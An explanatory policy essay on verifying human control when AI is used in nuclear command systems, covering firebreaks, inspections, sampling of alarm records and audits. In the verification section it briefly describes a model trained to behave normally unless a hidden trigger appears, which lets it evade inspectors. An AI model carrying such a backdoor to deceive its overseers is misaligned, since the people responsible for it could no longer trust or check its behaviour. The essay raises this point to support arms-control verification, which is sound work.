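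Su and colleagues doubt that states will renounce whole technologies that promise an advantage, so they also suggest rules of conduct. They point to American–Soviet agreements on incidents at sea and dangerous military activities, and to a voluntary 2014 naval code that China, France, Russia and the United States have joined. Such rules could address the threat to second-strike forces, which few other proposals cover, but they would be awkward to draft. A navy can't promise to keep its underwater drones ten kilometres from a missile submarine if it doesn't know where the submarine is, and the submarine's owner won't reveal its location. A rule against attacking early-warning radars would be easier to write because everyone knows where they are, but a country under invasion, such as Ukraine, would have good reason to refuse it.

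The Arms Control Association wants technical talks on "firebreaks", automated barriers in a command system that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. One firebreak might be a transmitter that accepts a launch order only from two people using physical keys and has no connection to the software that recommends responses. The European Leadership Network runs the *Firebreaks* project with the association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab to produce a menu of such safeguards. The partners plan to try them in tabletop exercises for the American system, then ask experts whether they would work in other nuclear-armed states. The network calls existing recommendations "tentative and scattershot", a fair criticism because few of them specify what an engineer or a watch officer should do differently.

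*Arms Control Today* published two features on the subject in November 2026. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The other feature, *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, shares most of its title with the Firebreaks project. Firebreaks could appeal to governments that dislike moratoriums, because a state could install one by itself and still use AI elsewhere. However, the state would find it hard to assure others that the firebreak is in place.

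### What could inspectors check?

Saltini notes that there is no simple way to verify that humans have the final say over nuclear use, and FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* lists the lack of verification among the ways AI could be destabilising. Deep learning makes verification even harder, because a model is a file of up to trillions of numbers, and reading them does not show what the model will do. Its makers could also train it to behave normally except when a particular signal appears, and an inspector who never sent that signal would find nothing wrong.

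Inspectors could test a model without reading it. The host would run the model on its own computers, and the inspectors would supply the inputs and see only whether it raised an alarm. To show that nobody had swapped the model between visits, the host could give the inspectors a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file that changes if the file does. But a matching fingerprint proves only that the inspectors tested the same file twice. To show that the real command centre runs this file, someone would have to calculate the fingerprint there, on equipment that both sides trust. The host would also insist on few tests, because unlimited testing would let the inspectors learn which signals the model misses.

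Procedures are easier to check than software, and they matter at least as much, since governments worry about people who trust a machine too much. A state could keep a record of every alarm and of what the officer did next, and let inspectors pick entries at random. If officers had skipped the comparison with a second sensor for one alarm in five, 20 random entries would contain at least one such case with probability

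1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99.

If they had skipped it for only one in twenty, the chance would fall to 64 per cent. The host could forge the records, so inspectors would also want to watch a drill in which trainers feed in a false alarm without telling the crew. The drill could take place in a training centre, away from the real equipment. The inspectors would learn whether the crew looked for other evidence and how long it took them.

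Inspectors could learn a lot from rules about staff. If a warning centre goes from ten officers on a shift to two after installing new software, those two can hardly check every alarm as carefully as before. Inspectors could also ask how much training officers get in the software's known faults, whether a second person has to agree before a warning goes up the chain, and what happened to the last officer who overruled the software.

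The Arms Control Association proposes independent audits. Auditors with security clearances from their own country could see far more than foreign auditors could. A rival might not believe their report, but the country's own leaders would learn whether their orders on human control had any effect.

States can also limit the harm AI could do without restricting the software itself, for example by storing warheads away from missiles. Inspectors know how to check such measures, since American and Russian teams counted warheads on each other's missiles under New START until 2020. The Arms Control Association similarly wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. But a state with vulnerable missiles might lose them all while checking an alarm, so this approach suits countries with well-hidden forces better than those with a few missiles in known places.

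A state determined to cheat could defeat most of these checks by showing inspectors one command centre and running another. How much this matters depends on what it would gain. A state that secretly removed the human check from its warning system would mostly harm itself, as would one that neglected its hotline. Moderate checking may therefore be enough for a promise about procedures, though it would be far too weak for a limit on warheads. The exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war and values speed above everything else, because it would have the strongest reason both to cheat and to refuse inspectors.

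Two rivals could tell each other in writing how they check missile warnings. India and Pakistan, for example, have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992, and they could add a page on who checks a warning and what other evidence that person must consult. A written exchange is more realistic than observation, because probably no nuclear-armed state would currently let foreigners watch a warning crew at work.
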